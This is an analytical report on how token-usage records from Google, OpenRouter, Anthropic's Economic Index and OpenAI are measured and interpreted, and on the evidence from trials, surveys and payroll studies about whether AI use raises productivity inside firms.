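How well companies can account for their token spending depends partly on what AI providers disclose. The Tokenomics Foundation, whose executive director is Storment, wants providers to agree on a common set of facts to publish. Its parent, the Linux Foundation, previously developed standards that made cloud services easier to compare. An open specification called FOCUS already puts usage and cost data from different providers into one format, so a company can add up its token use across providers and match it to its cloud bills.

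A common format doesn't make tokens comparable, because sellers use different tokenizers. Sellers could help by publishing the token count for a standard text or the cost of a standard task. The foundation relies on providers to cooperate, and those that sell software subscriptions without showing token use have the least reason to. Storment reports that some software companies have started showing customers their token use, but many have not.

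## What usage records show about the work AI does

Few sellers disclose what a standard task costs, but several announce how many tokens they process. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. Customers using Google's models through the API accounted for 19 billion tokens a minute at the time. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October they were using nearly 32 billion a minute, 40% more than three months before.

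Microsoft counted more than 500 trillion tokens in the year to June 2025 on the Azure service it uses to sell access to AI models. In October 2026 it reported growth in credits instead. The number of Copilot customers using credits rose by over 75% in a quarter, and GitHub customers more than doubled the credits they spent on agents (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). GitHub's credits are amounts of money, so their growth shows rising spending but not necessarily rising token use. China's National Data Administration, which publishes a national count of tokens, put daily use at more than 30 trillion in mid-2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

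Converted to months of 30 days, the totals look like this:

| Count | Period | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion |
| Google, customers' API use | October 2026 | 1.4 quadrillion |
| China, official count | Mid-2025 | 0.9 quadrillion |
| OpenRouter | Average, December 2025 to November 2026 | 0.26 quadrillion |
| Microsoft Azure | Average, year to June 2025 | 0.04 quadrillion |

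### Why the totals can't be added or compared

In May, API customers accounted for only about a quarter of Google's total tokens. Google's own developers used another 3 trillion a day, about 3% of the total if Google counts them. Most of the rest must come from products such as the AI summaries in Google Search, which are free and have 2.5 billion monthly users. Google can raise the total by showing summaries on more searches, even if no business buys more AI.

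Adding the counts together would count some tokens twice. When a developer sends a request to Gemini through OpenRouter, OpenRouter records the tokens and Google probably does too. The units also differ, because companies split text with different tokenizers. In the 40-step agent task priced earlier, 95% of the tokens were input that the model had already read, so a company that counts those in full would report about 20 times as many tokens as one that counts only new text. Google doesn't say in its announcement which method it uses.

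Growth rates differ almost as much as levels. Google's API customers used 7 billion tokens a minute in the autumn of 2025, according to the earnings call that Tunguz quotes in *google earnings q4 2025*, so their use grew about 4.6-fold in a year. OpenRouter's annual total grew 25-fold, but it was gaining customers quickly, so its growth is a poor guide to the market's. These figures are easy to misread, even for experienced readers. Tunguz, an investor, describes 430 trillion tokens as Google's yearly rate at the end of 2025, but 10 billion a minute comes to that many every month.

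Converting token counts to money is also unreliable. Pichai said that the top companies use about a trillion tokens a day and would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of that work to Google's cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. That 80% is 292 trillion tokens a year, so the companies would have to save at least $3.42 per million tokens. The firms in Ramp's data paid an average of $1.15 per million in March. At that price, the 292 trillion tokens would cost $336 million in total, about a third of the saving Pichai expected. His claim makes sense only if these companies use much more expensive models than Ramp's customers or get far less of their input from a cache.

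Some usage milestones are less impressive when converted to dollars. More than 375 Google Cloud customers each used over a trillion tokens in the year to May, and Tunguz reports that over 250 Microsoft customers were on course to do so. At Ramp's September average of $0.68 per million, a trillion tokens would cost $680,000, a large but not extraordinary software bill for a big company. In early December, Google announced that customers had used 100 trillion tokens on Gemini 4 Neon through the API less than three weeks after its launch. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* points out that this figure doesn't measure revenue. It doesn't show growth either, since customers may have moved work to Neon from older Gemini models.

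### What OpenRouter's customers do

To learn what tokens are for, someone has to look at the requests. Aubakirova and colleagues did this indirectly for more than 100 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processed in the two years to November 2025. They had no access to the text. They used labels that OpenRouter had produced in four steps:

1. OpenRouter offers customers a discount for agreeing to share their data.
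2. Its software draws a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and answers.
3. It sends up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google service that assigns subjects, such as "Computers & Electronics/Programming", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. It drops labels with a score below 0.5.

The researchers then grouped the subjects into broad categories, such as programming, translation and role-play.

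Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by November. The November figure is more reliable than the earlier one, because consistent labels exist only from May 2025. Programming's share of requests was probably smaller than its share of tokens, because the researchers found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming has half of the tokens and its requests are 3.5 times as long as other requests, it accounts for about 22% of requests.

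The labels are least certain for the longest prompts. A thousand characters of English are about 250 tokens, while programming requests often had more than 20,000, so the classifier received about 1% of such a prompt. An agent's prompt usually starts with its standing instructions. If those describe a coding assistant, the classifier may label everything the agent does as programming, even a sales forecast that it calculates by writing a short program.

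Aubakirova and colleagues also found several signs that agents were spreading. Models that reason before answering grew from a negligible share of tokens at the start of 2025 to more than half. The average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, mostly because of programming, while the average answer grew from 150 tokens to 400. More requests ended with the model calling a tool. No single sign is proof, since a long prompt can also come from a person pasting a contract into a chat, but together they fit the way agents work.

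The spread of agents also inflates programming's share of tokens. If programmers sent as much new text as all other customers combined, but the programmers' agents processed each piece of text 20 times while everyone else's text was processed once, programming would make up 95% of tokens. This effect probably explains some of the rise from 11% to 50%, though the data don't show how much.

Open-weight models reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. The share from Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. The researchers thought the overall open-weight share had settled at roughly 30%, but it more than doubled in the following year. Just over half of open-weight tokens, or about a sixth of all tokens on OpenRouter, went to role-play, while only 15 to 20% of open-weight tokens went to programming. Most spending on programming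 went to closed models, and Anthropic received over 60% of programming spending for most of the period.

The study's claim that OpenRouter's data are representative of large-scale use is hard to accept. Employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote it, and OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers and start-ups. The data exclude direct purchases from model makers, ChatGPT use through an employer's seat (by accountants, for example), and models that companies run on their own chips. The study acknowledges that total use of small models may have grown even though their share on OpenRouter fell, because small models are the ones companies most often run themselves.

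This bias probably makes programming look more common than it is among businesses generally. But programming's share is large outside OpenRouter too, since engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

### How a model classifies conversations

Anthropic can study its customers' work more closely because it processes the text. Its Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, with data going back to January 2025. Anthropic (2026) treats conversations on Claude.ai as consumer use and requests through the API as mostly business use.

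The system takes a sample of transcripts (a million conversations for the February 2026 data), removes identifying details, and has Claude classify each one by answering a fixed set of questions. Claude identifies which task the conversation matches in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. It also records whether the task is for work, coursework or personal use, how long a person would need for it without AI, and whether Claude succeeded. The system adds up the answers, and Anthropic's researchers see totals and descriptions of large groups of similar requests, but not the conversations.

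This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody checks individual labels in the normal course of the work. Random mistakes largely cancel out in a big sample. Systematic ones don't, and they distort rare categories the most. Suppose 5% of conversations are about law, and the model recognises 90% of them but also labels 3% of all other conversations as legal. It will report

0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% = 7.4%

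which is almost half as much again as the true share. A sample ten times the size would give the same wrong answer.

Transcripts don't contain all the information needed to label them accurately. A user who stops replying may have got what they needed or given up. Claude also judges the success of its own work, without knowing whether the program later crashed or the client rejected the memo. It doesn't know the user's job either, so a shop owner who asks for help with an advertising plan counts towards marketing managers. Such errors carry over to anything calculated from the labels, including Anthropic's estimate of national productivity gains.

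### How much business use is automated

The Index divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or uses it to learn. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API was automation.

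The 77% figure is an upper estimate of how much work happens without human involvement, because the classifier covers only what passes through the API. If a lawyer clicks "summarise" in a legal program and spends an hour correcting the result, the API receives one instruction and returns one answer. The record looks fully automated because it leaves out the lawyer's corrections. API use is probably still more automated than chat, since software sends the requests.

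On Claude.ai, the balance has moved back and forth. Anthropic (2026) gave these shares in its January report:

| Data from | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have led people to work with Claude more collaboratively. In the API data for November, 46% of requests were for computer and mathematical tasks, and fixing software faults alone accounted for one in ten requests. Office and administrative tasks had risen by three percentage points to 13%. Because API use is mostly automated, Anthropic took this as a sign that businesses were handing over routine work such as sorting email and processing documents.

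In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) found that automation in the API data had changed direction, falling sharply between November and February. This probably had more to do with which products used the API than with businesses taking work back from AI. Programmers had been moving from Claude.ai to the coding agent Claude Code, which by then made up a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each as a separate task. A programmer who gives the agent a new instruction every few minutes adds many records that look collaborative.

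Other API uses were becoming more automated at the same time. Workflows that find potential customers and write sales emails to them at least doubled their share in three months, as did workflows that monitor financial markets and propose trades. An average over all API requests hides such changes when programming dominates the total.

Claude.ai was attracting more casual users. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total between November and February, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays. The average wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Because new users had joined and much of the programming had moved elsewhere, these changes don't show that businesses were using AI for simpler work.

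In June 2026, Anthropic compared chat with Claude Code. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of conversation, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. The product therefore affects how automated a task looks, and a firm that moves its staff from chat to agents may delegate much more without changing what it produces.

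Anthropic last updated the Index's public dashboard on 26 June, but it has published other studies since. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Agent hours and human hours aren't equivalent, though, and one employee can start several agents and use only the best one's output. Non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote, so at that volume, more agent hours and tokens are likely to mean more unread text.

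Anthropic's November study of scientific research covered 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions on Claude and 48.1% on Claude Code, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Yet the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis did. Usage records show where people find AI convenient, which may not be where they do their most important work.

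### Whether tokens track the value of work

The June report makes the bolder claim that conversations use more tokens when the work is more valuable. If this held for individual firms, investors and economists could estimate the value of AI's output from token counts.

Anthropic looked only at work conversations in chat and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. It counted all the tokens that Claude processed and generated in each conversation, including reasoning. It matched each conversation to a task, each task to the occupation that usually performs it, and each occupation to its median wage. It then divided the occupations into three wage groups with about the same number of conversations in each. A typical conversation in the highest-paid group used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the lowest-paid group.

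Conversations in the best-paid group used more tokens because Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Multiplying these gives 2.05, which accounts for almost the whole gap. Users in this group also switched on extended reasoning slightly more often, in 34% of conversations compared with 31%.

People in different occupations also ask for different things. A conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation uses about a fifth as many. Anthropic calculates that the mix of outputs accounts for 44% of the rise in tokens as wages rise. If the same percentage applies to the gap between the top and bottom groups (on a logarithmic scale), the mix of outputs would make the best-paid group's conversations about 1.4 times as long as the lowest-paid group's. Longer conversations about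 the same type of output would account for the remaining factor of 1.5.

Individual occupations can be far from the trend:

| Occupation | Median hourly wage | Compared with | Wage ratio | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | $80 | Editors ($37) | 2.2 | About 2.5 |
| Pharmacists | $68 | Statistical assistants ($24) | 2.8 | About 0.05 |

Pharmacists' conversations use a twentieth as many tokens as those of statistical assistants. If they followed the pattern of the first pair, they would use over three times as many. A likely reason is that pharmacists ask short questions with short answers, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. The answer may cost a fraction of a cent even if it prevents a death. Statistical assistants are more likely to give Claude long tables to process.

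The pharmacist example illustrates a general weakness in the argument, which is that wages are assigned by occupation rather than by the value of the output. A marketing manager's conversation about one slogan is assigned the same $80 wage as a conversation about the launch of a major product, so the data can't show whether the more valuable conversation uses more tokens. They show only that Claude uses more tokens on the kinds of work that better-paid people do.

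Anthropic's interpretation has some support. An hour saved on a marketing manager's work is worth about twice as much to an employer as an hour saved on an editor's. But estimating value from tokens also requires knowing how much time each conversation saved and whether the result was any good. A conversation can run long because the first answer was wrong and the user had to keep asking. In Anthropic's own November 2025 data, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

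Prices would provide a better test, but many people who use chat or Cowork pay a flat fee or nothing, so the length of a conversation is a poor guide to what they would pay for it. The behaviour of API customers, who pay by the token, weakly supports Anthropic's view. In the February data, Anthropic found that they used the expensive Opus models more for better-paid tasks. Opus's share rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 of hourly wage, about twice as much as on Claude.ai. API customers seem to save the costly models for work they consider valuable or difficult.

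Differences between models probably explain little of the 2.07 figure, although Anthropic didn't adjust the token counts for them and some newer Claude models split text into more tokens. At the February rate for Claude.ai, a $50 difference in hourly wage would change Opus's share by only 7.5 percentage points. If Opus needed 40% more tokens for the same text, that change in share would widen the gap by about 3%. The effect could be larger if Opus also writes longer answers.

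Anthropic also concludes that AI is helping people with their most valuable tasks more than replacing them, because users take more turns in conversations about those tasks. The choice of data favours that conclusion because the comparison leaves out Claude Code and the API, where people delegate the most.

A firm could still use the finding as a rough guide to its AI budget. If it gives an AI tool to both its marketing managers and its editors, it should expect the managers to use more tokens per conversation, but this would not show that the managers produce more value.

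### OpenAI's enterprise data

OpenAI's report *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) found that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens rose about 320-fold in 12 months. OpenAI took this as evidence that companies were building more capable models into their products and services.

The increase is so large mainly because the use of reasoning tokens started near zero. OpenAI released the full version of its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024, so most organisations had used few reasoning tokens a year before the report. Suppose a firm used 10 million tokens a month in late 2024, of which 10,000 were for reasoning. If its total only doubles to 20 million but reasoning rises to 16% of that, it uses 3.2 million reasoning tokens a month, 320 times as many as before.

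Customers may be using more reasoning without having decided to. When a firm replaces an older model with one that reasons by default, its use of reasoning tokens jumps even if its employees ask the same questions. The figure is also an average per organisation, which a few very heavy users can raise, as they do in Ramp's spending data.

The same report also includes message counts, which measure more directly what people did. Weekly messages on ChatGPT Enterprise grew about eightfold in a year, but the average worker sent only 30% more. Most of the growth must have come from additional users, whose number rose roughly sixfold. These figures show rapid adoption, but they don't show that each organisation did anything close to 320 times as much with AI.

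Each source covers a different part of business use:

| Source | What it covers | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's token totals | All of Google's products, with customers' API use given separately | The purpose of the tokens; free use makes up much of the overall total |
| Microsoft's credit figures | Growth in metered use of Copilot and GitHub | Work included in flat fees, and the number of tokens |
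| China's official count | The scale of use in one country | Who paid, and what the tokens were for |
| OpenRouter's records | Model, time and token count for every request, and the subject of a small sample | Large private contracts, seats and self-hosted models; developers and start-ups count for too much |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks, types of output and how people work with Claude | Other companies' models, users' real jobs and what happened to the output |
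| OpenAI's enterprise report | Growth in reasoning tokens and messages among its business customers | The low starting point of the token figure, and whether more reasoning led to better work |

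## Whether AI use raises productivity inside firms

Token records show how much text a model processed for a firm, but not whether the firm got more done. For token use to raise productivity, someone has to finish a task faster and use the saved time well. The firm as a whole then has to produce more or spend less, and the change has to appear in its accounts.

Gains can disappear at any of these steps. Suppose each paralegal at a law firm spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week summarising contracts, and AI cuts that time by 40%, or four hours. If checking the summaries takes one hour, three are left. If half of those go to work that clients pay for and half to unnecessary memos, the gain is 1.5 hours, or under 4% of the week. Even that gain is lost if a partner has to sign off every document and has no time for more. If the firm passes the saving on through lower fees, its revenue doesn't rise,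 although its clients get more for their money.

### Experiments on single tasks

Before 2025, most experiments tested chatbots or tools that suggest the next few lines of code, and many found large gains. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites a 14% rise in the rate at which one company's customer service staff resolved problems, and a 40% cut in the time professionals needed for a writing task. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a 55.8% gain for programmers on a set exercise, writing a small web server. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found a 26% gain in completed tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

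METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in a trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source programs they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable. They knew their programs well, so AI was probably less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer.

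METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

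A trial understates AI's benefit when developers hold back the tasks AI would help with most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer holds back half of the second group, the trial will show a saving of 27%. METR's data provide some evidence of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could partly tell which tasks AI would help with, so the ones they withheld would probably have raised the average.

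Both trials used models much weaker than the ones firms buy today. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much agents help programmers now. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is more likely to still hold, because it doesn't depend on a particular model.

### From code to finished software

Newer evidence on agents comes mostly from records of programmers' work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public records of more than 100,000 developers' work on GitHub with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It compares each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

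The table shows how much activity increased after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Activity relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
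| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Measured gains from AI use are smaller when the measure is closer to a finished product. Some of the difference arises because lines of code are a bad measure of work, since an agent may write 500 lines where a person would write 100. But commits nearly tripled while releases rose by only 30%, which suggests that the steps between commit and release held developers back.

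Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review time. If code and review have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of one stage is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

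where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code with no extra review raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it much further. Doubling both code and review doubles output. A firm in this position gains more from faster review than from buying more tokens to write code.

The estimates aren't from a randomised trial. A developer may start using an agent just as a big project begins, which would make the agent look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The number of releases may also take longer to increase than the amount of code.

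They also checked whether people were using more software. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less so on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces they studied. The extra apps may be low quality, or users may need time to find them. Marketplace data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could still save them money.

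Similar bottlenecks appear inside companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done in May 2026, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. The paper also reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, where engineers approve it, and that agents at the payments company Stripe complete over 1,300 pull requests a week containing no human-written code. These figures measure how much coding the companies have handed to AI, but not whether their products improved or how long engineers spent on approval.

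### Workers' own estimates

The largest estimates of productivity gains come from surveys of workers, which are the weakest evidence. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question.

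Time saved on tasks can overstate the value gained from AI, because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than they could by hand. If the dashboard isn't important to the project, it adds little value despite the many hours apparently saved. Asking people how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI counts all of those hours as savings, even if they would never have spent them.

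Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public output that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. Similarly, Anthropic reports that the 81,000 people it interviewed in December 2025 described large productivity gains, but all of them were Claude users, and people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it.

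METR (2026) also estimated time savings without asking workers. It had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven staff members in January 2026 and judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher considers these figures a soft upper bound and thinks the true gains were substantially lower. The method avoids workers' flattering estimates of their own gains, but it still counts tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

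### What executives report

Executives see a firm's sales and staffing as well as individual tasks. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They measured AI's effect on labour productivity by asking directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also calculated an implied effect by asking how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracting the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue. An executive who credits AI with 1% more revenue and no change in staff reports an implied productivity gain of 1%.

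| Average gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

In 2025, at least three-quarters of firms had no implied productivity gain. Among firms that had invested in AI, the average implied gain was between 0.8% and 1.5%, depending on the sector.

Baslandze and colleagues think the direct answers are higher because better work takes time to turn into sales. In each sector, the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly matched the gain implied by their expectations for 2026. But the executives made both estimates at the same time, so the match may show only that they expected revenue to catch up. They may also have overestimated how much AI had improved output, as the developers in METR's study did.

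The implied measure can miss cost savings. If a firm replaces an outside copywriting agency with AI and its revenue and staff don't change, its costs fall but its implied gain is zero. This may partly explain why Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains at firms that bought AI to develop products or reach customers than at firms that bought it to cut costs.

Neither measure subtracts the cost of the AI. At a firm with the survey's median revenue of $46 million and median staff of 118, a 0.6% gain is worth about $2,300 per employee. AI spending in the Barrero survey described earlier averaged $1,358 per employee in 2025, which would offset more than half of that gain. Most firms spend far less than the average, so the cost matters mainly for heavy users.

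Yotzov and colleagues found even smaller effects in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. 89% said AI had not changed sales per employee over the past three years, and the average gain across all firms was 0.29% over the whole period. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and 2.3% in the United States, though 60% still expected no effect.

These figures are approximate because executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted a small increase (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm gained half a percent could easily have chosen "no impact", since ordinary changes in sales would hide an effect that small. The two surveys took place at about the same time, but American executives reported a gain of 1.8% in one year in the first and less than 0.3% over three years in the second. The second survey's question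 was about sales per employee, so its result is closer to the implied gain of 0.6% than to the direct answers. The measured gain evidently depends a lot on how researchers define productivity.

Both surveys ended before most of 2026's models came out. They are good evidence that AI had changed little at the typical firm by the end of 2025, but they can't rule out larger gains since then.

### How large task gains become small firm gains

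Besides bottlenecks and wasted time, part of the explanation is that people still spend most of their working hours without AI. In August 2026, American workers used generative AI in 5.3% of work hours, according to the worker survey described earlier. If AI cuts the time for a task by 25%, an hour of work with it replaces an hour and twenty minutes without it. Spread over all working hours, the saving is 5.3% × ⅓, or about 1.8%. Even if AI halved the time for every task they used it on, the saving would be only 5.3%. This calculation underestimates the gain where agents work in the background, because their users can do something else in the meantime.

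Heavy use is also concentrated in a few firms. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), the top tenth of American firms expected to spend at least $2,800 per employee on AI in 2026, at least 14 times as much as the median firm. If each firm in that tenth became 5% more productive and the others didn't change, the average gain across all firms would be 0.5%. A survey could then correctly report almost no effect at most firms even though a few had gained a good deal.

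A task experiment usually measures the gain on work where people use AI, while a firm survey averages over all the firm's work and often over firms that barely use AI.

### Evidence from accounts and payrolls

*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, links a survey of Italian firms with at least 50 employees to their balance sheets and social security records, so its results do not rely on executives' judgement of what AI achieved. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing changes over time at firms that used AI with changes at other firms. Firms that adopted AI became more productive per worker and more profitable. They employed more white-collar workers and fewer blue-collar ones, with no detectable change in total employment.

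This is evidence of real gains, but not necessarily from language models. The survey question listed cloud computing, robotics, and predictive and generative AI as examples of artificial intelligence. A factory that installed robots could have answered yes, and robots could explain the fall in blue-collar jobs better than chatbots. The survey took place in the third quarter of 2024, when only 11% of the firms used AI, and it didn't measure how much they used. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between firms, such as location, but a firm may buy new technology because its business is already improving.

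Ropele and Tagliabracci cite another European study, by Aldasoro and colleagues, in which AI raised labour productivity by giving workers more capital, mainly at medium-sized and large firms. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the implied gain at American firms to more capital per worker. How the studies define AI may explain some of the difference, since robots are capital and a chatbot subscription is an operating expense.

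Payroll studies have found little change in overall employment. Yotzov and colleagues cite Danish research that found chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment by 2024, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. They also cite a study of American payroll records that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks such trends with the payroll company ADP in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

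These studies are about jobs rather than productivity, and measures of an occupation's exposure to AI don't show which employers use it.

### AI spending and growth in staff

Kharazian and colleagues linked firms' AI spending to the size of their workforce by matching payment records from Ramp to employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months and called the top third high-intensity.

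Over the two years after adoption, high-intensity adopters had on average 10.2% more staff than if they had followed the comparison firms' trend. The estimate for other adopters was −0.6%, which was not statistically significant. The gap at high-intensity firms grew from about 2% after three months to 32% after 18 months. Entry-level jobs grew by 12%. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a small group of growing firms can hire more young people while others hire fewer.

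The main difficulty is that growing firms buy more AI. In the year before adoption, the median high-intensity firm had increased its staff by 8.9%, compared with 5.4% for other adopters and 1.6% for firms that never adopted AI. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared adopters only with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity.

That comparison removes many differences between firms, but not differences in timing. Suppose two similar start-ups each raise $10 million, one a year after the other, and both immediately buy coding agents and start hiring. For a year, the first will have AI and a growing staff while the second has neither, even if AI has no effect on hiring. Such cases could be common, since over a third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with under a tenth of firms that never adopted. High-intensity adopters also differed significantly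 from the comparison firms in 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, more than would be expected by chance.

The study's measure of intensity may add to the problem because it divides AI spending in the first three months by the number of staff before adoption. If a firm with 20 employees hires five more in those months and buys a seat for everyone, its spending per original employee is 25% higher than if it had hired nobody. Fast hiring can therefore put a firm in the high-intensity group.

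The amounts spent are also small. High-intensity firms had about 27 employees and spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month when they adopted AI, or roughly $11,000 a year for a firm of average size. A 10.2% increase in staff is 2.7 people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. It is hard to believe that each dollar of AI spending typically led to $30 of extra payroll, although some firms probably spent much more on AI later, and a cheap tool can occasionally make a new product possible. The spending is more likely to be partly a sign that these firms were about to expand anyway.

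The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software companies. Kharazian and colleagues make a reasonable case that early heavy users of AI were not shrinking, but they can't show that those firms became more productive, because their data don't include revenue or output. If a firm hires 10% more people and sells 5% more, its labour productivity falls.

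In another study using Ramp's data, Stevens found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT's release later spent less on them and more on AI, according to Kharazian and colleagues. Their AI spending rose by about three cents for each dollar that their freelancer spending fell. If AI did the same work, they saved about 97 cents of each dollar cut. But some firms may have dropped the work or given it to employees, whose time the comparison leaves out.

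### Experiments on whole firms

Randomly assigning firms to AI support avoids the bias that arises when growing firms buy more AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the most informative such trial so far, which involved 515 start-ups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*), every firm received API credits, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

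Firms in the first group found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment but had the same demand for labour. Both groups had the same access to AI, so the trial suggests that knowing where to use tokens can matter more than having access to them.

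The revenue result needs some care because the programme lasted ten weeks and some firms started with no revenue. One went from nothing to $40,000 with four customers. The largest gains were among the top 10% of firms, so the typical firm did not see its revenue nearly double. The case studies also covered business models, and some of that advice might have helped a firm that never used AI. A company with thousands of employees and established products can't rearrange its work as easily as a start-up.

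To measure the effect of AI spending itself, researchers could recruit firms that all want to expand their AI use and give a random half of them a large token budget for two years. The other half would carry on as before. Researchers would record hours worked, revenue, purchased inputs and token use in both groups, then compare value added per hour after subtracting the full cost of the AI. The trial would still work if some firms ignored the budget or others bought their own tokens, provided the first group used substantially more AI on average.

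Such a trial would have to be large, because firms' revenues vary for many other reasons. A common rule for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is

firms needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

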